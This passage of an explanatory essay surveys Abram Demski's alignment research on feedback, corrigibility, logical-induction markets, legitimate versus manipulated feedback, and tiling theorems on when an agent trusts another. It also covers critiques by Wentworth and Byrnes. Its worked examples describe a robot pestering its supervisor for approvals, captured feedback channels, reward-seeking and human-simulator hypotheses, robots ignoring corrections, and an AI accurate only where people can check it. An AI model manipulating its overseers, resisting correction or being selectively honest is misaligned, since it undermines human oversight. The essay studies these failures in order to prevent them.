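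Shah was more persuaded by a different argument, that the method would do as well as its designers could, given the limits of human reasoning. Demski has told another reader that this is his goal. Anyone who could say what a better mechanism would do differently could tell the system, which would take the advice into account. This standard is attractive, but it presupposes that the system understands the advice, and Demski's construction lacks reinterpretable feedback.

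John Wentworth proposes starting with a communication prior, under which the system assumes that someone is trying to tell it something. The system then infers what the person meant from their choice of this message over the others available.

Suppose a supervisor wants the robot to sweep room A, sweep room B or mop room B, and can say only one word: "sweep", "mop", "A" or "B". She says "sweep". Taken literally, this fits two of the tasks equally well. But if she had wanted room A swept, she could have said "A", which fits only one task, so the robot infers that she wants it to sweep room B.

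The inference fails if she instead picks any word that fits. "Sweep" is then equally likely to mean either room, so the robot will go to the wrong one half the time. Wentworth recognises that people aren't ideal communicators, so his system needs at least a rough model of how a person chooses messages. He suggests that the system could treat even its own source code as a message from its designers, which might let it recognise some of their programming errors.

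Demski agrees that his own proposal leaves out the fact that people are trying to communicate. But he objects that Wentworth's system begins with a particular model of communication and might never get beyond it. Treating the source code as a message might overcome this, but Demski thinks that would be very difficult. He would prefer to build a system that can learn at every level and then teach it about communication. Both systems still need a good start, since Wentworth's has to begin with a roughly correct model of people and Demski's has to understand the lessons. A captured channel is a particular problem for Wentworth's system, because whoever is sending "good" every time isn't trying to tell the robot what the evaluator thinks.

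### True statements that someone has selected

A source can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose an inspector has checked room B ten times. She found it clean eight times if the room is well kept, and three times if it is badly kept. Either way, she reports just three checks, all of them clean.

If she chose the three checks at random, the chance of this report is 47% for a well-kept room and 0.8% for a badly kept one, so the report multiplies the odds that the room is well kept by 56. If she always reports three clean checks, the report is equally likely either way and the robot learns nothing from it. The robot therefore has to update on the fact that she chose to report those checks, which requires a hypothesis about how she chooses.

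In a 2020 post on filtered evidence, Demski showed that fully accounting for how a source selects what it reports can be impossible. Suppose a listener believes that the speaker is honest and gives some probability to every computable rule for choosing what to say. If the listener's beliefs are also minimally consistent, so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than one, then no program can compute those beliefs. This result assumes the listener considers every computable rule, so it doesn't rule out a robot handling the inspector with a short list of hypotheses. But it counts against the hope that an agent could deal with selective sources just by being a sufficiently open-minded Bayesian.

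### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a theory for agents that can't work out all the consequences of what they know. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains it as a change to a traditional argument for the laws of probability, which says that someone whose beliefs break those laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That argument assumes that working out logical consequences takes no effort. Logical induction requires only that no betting strategy that is easy to describe and compute can exploit the agent.

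The method works like a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the system's probability for the statement. The traders are programs, and those that exploit systematic errors in the prices grow richer and gain influence over later prices. The central guarantee is that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. No trader needs to describe the world completely and correctly, whereas Solomonoff's theory needs at least one hypothesis that does.

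Demski uses this market to distinguish partial from complete feedback. With partial feedback, the system gets feedback on some statements and has to infer the rest. In reinforcement learning, for example, it gets feedback on readings and rewards but not on whether room B is clean. With complete feedback, the trainer can insert any trader into the market. The new trader can bet on any statement and can cancel another trader's influence by working out that trader's bets and making the opposite ones.

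For example, suppose each price in a simplified market is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their money. The existing traders all give a probability of 0.9 to the statement that the sensor in room B is accurate. The trainer has looked at the floor, so she inserts a trader that gives it 0.1 and has as much money as all the others combined. The price falls to 0.5. The correction lasts because no reading can settle the statement, so the new trader doesn't lose its money.

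A mistaken correction would last just as long. The trainer can now give the system information that its sensor can't provide, but the system is no better able to check whether she is right.

### Is complete feedback necessary?

Demski considers complete feedback a weak form of corrigibility, or openness to correction, and argues that it is necessary but not sufficient for safety. If trainers can give feedback only on some statements, harmful hypotheses that agree with all that feedback will survive, including the reward-seeking hypothesis in reinforcement learning. A system that answers questions could learn to report what a person would believe instead of what is true, a failure Paul Christiano has called the human simulator.

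"Necessary" seems too strong without further conditions. Designers might keep the harmful hypotheses out from the start. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggests that the part of the system that models the world could use a limited type of model that can't contain a scheming agent, since the system's ability to act would come from how its parts fit together. Byrnes also asks why observation-utility agents wouldn't solve the tampering problem in principle. They might, but the stuck sensor in room B could still mislead them. Demski does show that if a system starts with harmful hypotheses and learns only from partial feedback, that feedback can't guarantee that the system will drop them.

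The claim that complete feedback isn't sufficient is easier to accept. The trainer has to recognise a harmful hypothesis and know which trader would counter it. A trader that starts with enough money could also place bets that influence her to reinforce it. And anyone who captures the channel she uses to insert traders can change any belief in the system, whereas a captured reward signal can deliver only false rewards. Demski has not formally proved any of this, and when a reader asked for the mathematics, he agreed that the idea needed a better write-up.

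Byrnes mainly criticizes the editing of beliefs. Any capable AI will have some process that keeps pushing its predictions towards what happens. If trainers insert a claim that makes those predictions worse, the process will work against the edit and may get around it.

In the simplified market, suppose the trainer inserts a trader that holds half of the money and gives a probability of 0.1 to an event that the other traders give 0.9. Suppose also that each trader's money is multiplied by a factor proportional to the probability it gave to what happened. If the event happens three times in a row, the inserted trader is left with about 0.14% of the money, so the trainer would have to keep replacing it.

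This criticism applies only to claims that observations can test. The claim that the sensor in room B is faulty isn't one of them, because traders who bet for it and traders who bet against it predict the same readings. Corrupted feedback does the most harm on untestable claims like this one, so the trainer's edits would tend to survive where the system most needs them.

Byrnes makes an exception for predictions that cause their own success. A system that acts on its predictions can predict that it will stand up, or that it will stay seated, and be right either way, so feedback that selects one of these predictions doesn't conflict with accuracy. Byrnes would describe this feedback as giving the system preferences, and thinks it is confusing to call it a change of belief. Demski replies that the same machinery can serve as both beliefs and preferences. The values in a Q-learning program,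 for example, are predictions of future reward, but they also determine what the program does. He adds that a system trained only for accuracy could still stumble into harmful self-fulfilling prophecies through the people who rely on it.

### Ignoring a correction or manipulating its source

In Demski's proposal, the system accepts all the feedback it has already received but needn't trust the feedback it expects to receive. In particular, trainers should teach it not to trust feedback it would get by manipulating people. He calls feedback legitimate when it doesn't come from manipulation, and he wants the system to work to keep its feedback legitimate.

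Suppose a supervisor approves 80% of a robot's plans when it simply asks, and all of them when it pesters her. If the robot counts every approval as 1, it averages 0.2 more per plan by pestering than by asking. If it counts approvals it got by pestering as 0, it averages 0.8 per plan by asking and 0 by pestering, so it has no incentive to pester.

The robot then has to decide which feedback to discount. It can't discount all the feedback it has influenced. If it honestly explains that its plan would flood the basement and the supervisor tells it to stop, its explanation caused the order, but the order is a correction it should follow. Any narrower test will sometimes reject legitimate corrections and sometimes accept corrupted feedback.

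How much those mistakes matter depends on the message. Suppose the robot receives 100 orders to stop and 100 approvals, and ten in each group are forged. The robot correctly judges 90% of the genuine messages and 90% of the forged ones in each group. Carrying out a harmful plan loses 20, and failing to carry out a useful one loses 10.

| | Total loss if the robot accepts every message | Total loss if it accepts only messages that seem legitimate |
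|---|---|---|
| Orders to stop | 10 × 10 = 100 | 9 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 190 |
| Approvals | 10 × 20 = 200 | 9 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 110 |

The robot should therefore be quicker to believe an order to stop than an approval, which makes the dilemma less severe but doesn't remove it. Some corrections, such as an order to shut off a leaking pipe, require action, and in those cases doing nothing isn't safe. The calculation also treats the number of illegitimate messages as fixed, but a robot that can gain by producing messages that pass its own test will produce more of them.

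The robot also has to learn from feedback what counts as legitimate. If new messages can change its standard, whoever captures the channel can teach it that captured messages are legitimate. If it judges new messages by the standard it already has, an early mistake can make it reject the correction. For example, a robot that has wrongly learned to distrust all remote messages will ignore any remote correction, so someone will have to correct it in person. Demski acknowledges that a great deal depends on the trainer's ability to give the system a robust concept of legitimacy, but he doesn't say how she could do it.

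### When would one agent leave another alone?

Demski has since approached the problem through a formal definition of trust. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later selves in this sense, and so has no motive to remove them. Applied to an AI and a human, the definition describes an AI that is content to let the human make her own decisions. Such an AI wouldn't want to manipulate her judgement, but it might still ignore her, because this kind of trust doesn't require it to act on her judgement.

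Their theorems concern a single agent's decisions. The agent follows updateless decision theory, which means it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation it would face. The version they favour, UDT 1.0, makes each choice separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself.

For example, an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other choice will be green with probability *p*, choosing green has an expected value of 10*p* dollars and choosing red 5(1 − *p*). It therefore chooses red if *p* is below one third, even though choosing green both times would be better. The agent would benefit from modifying itself to make both choices together.

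The main theorem is that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself, under these assumptions:

- The environment doesn't reward or punish the agent for how it thinks, only for what it does.
- Each self-modification changes one decision, and the agent knows exactly what the change will be.
- The agent expects no coordination failures of the relevant kind.
- It knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, though it needn't know what they will be.
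- It expects whatever it later chooses to be at least as good as the best available option looks now.

Demski and colleagues admit that the last assumption, which they call "Faith in Joint Argmax", is rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later attempt to weaken it, allows a gap in the agent's estimate that is supposed to disappear on average as the agent learns. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and expect some limits on self-modification to remain in any realistic version. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it can't see all of the consequences in a finite time.

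Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. Instead, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation. This better describes a house robot that might short-circuit itself by standing in the shower, because the damage is a side effect of an ordinary action. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

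It is much easier for an agent to decide whether to trust its own later choices than whether to trust a supervisor, because it shares its later self's goals and knows that self's decision rule. It may not know the supervisor's goals or decision rule, and she may be unsure of her own goals. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) notes that assistance games assume a human who knows her own values. He hopes to model AI systems that align with people who are still uncertain about their values, and he suspects, but hasn't yet shown, that this will solve the problem of corrigibility.

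According to his mentor page at MATS, a research training programme, Abram Demski has more recently turned to a model with two logical inductors. One represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other represents progress in AI. The question is when one should trust the other. The AI's past accuracy would be good evidence if the human inductor could check enough of the AI's statements for itself. For the statements it can't check, it would have to assume that the AI is equally reliable, but an AI that could tell which statements people could check might be accurate only about those.
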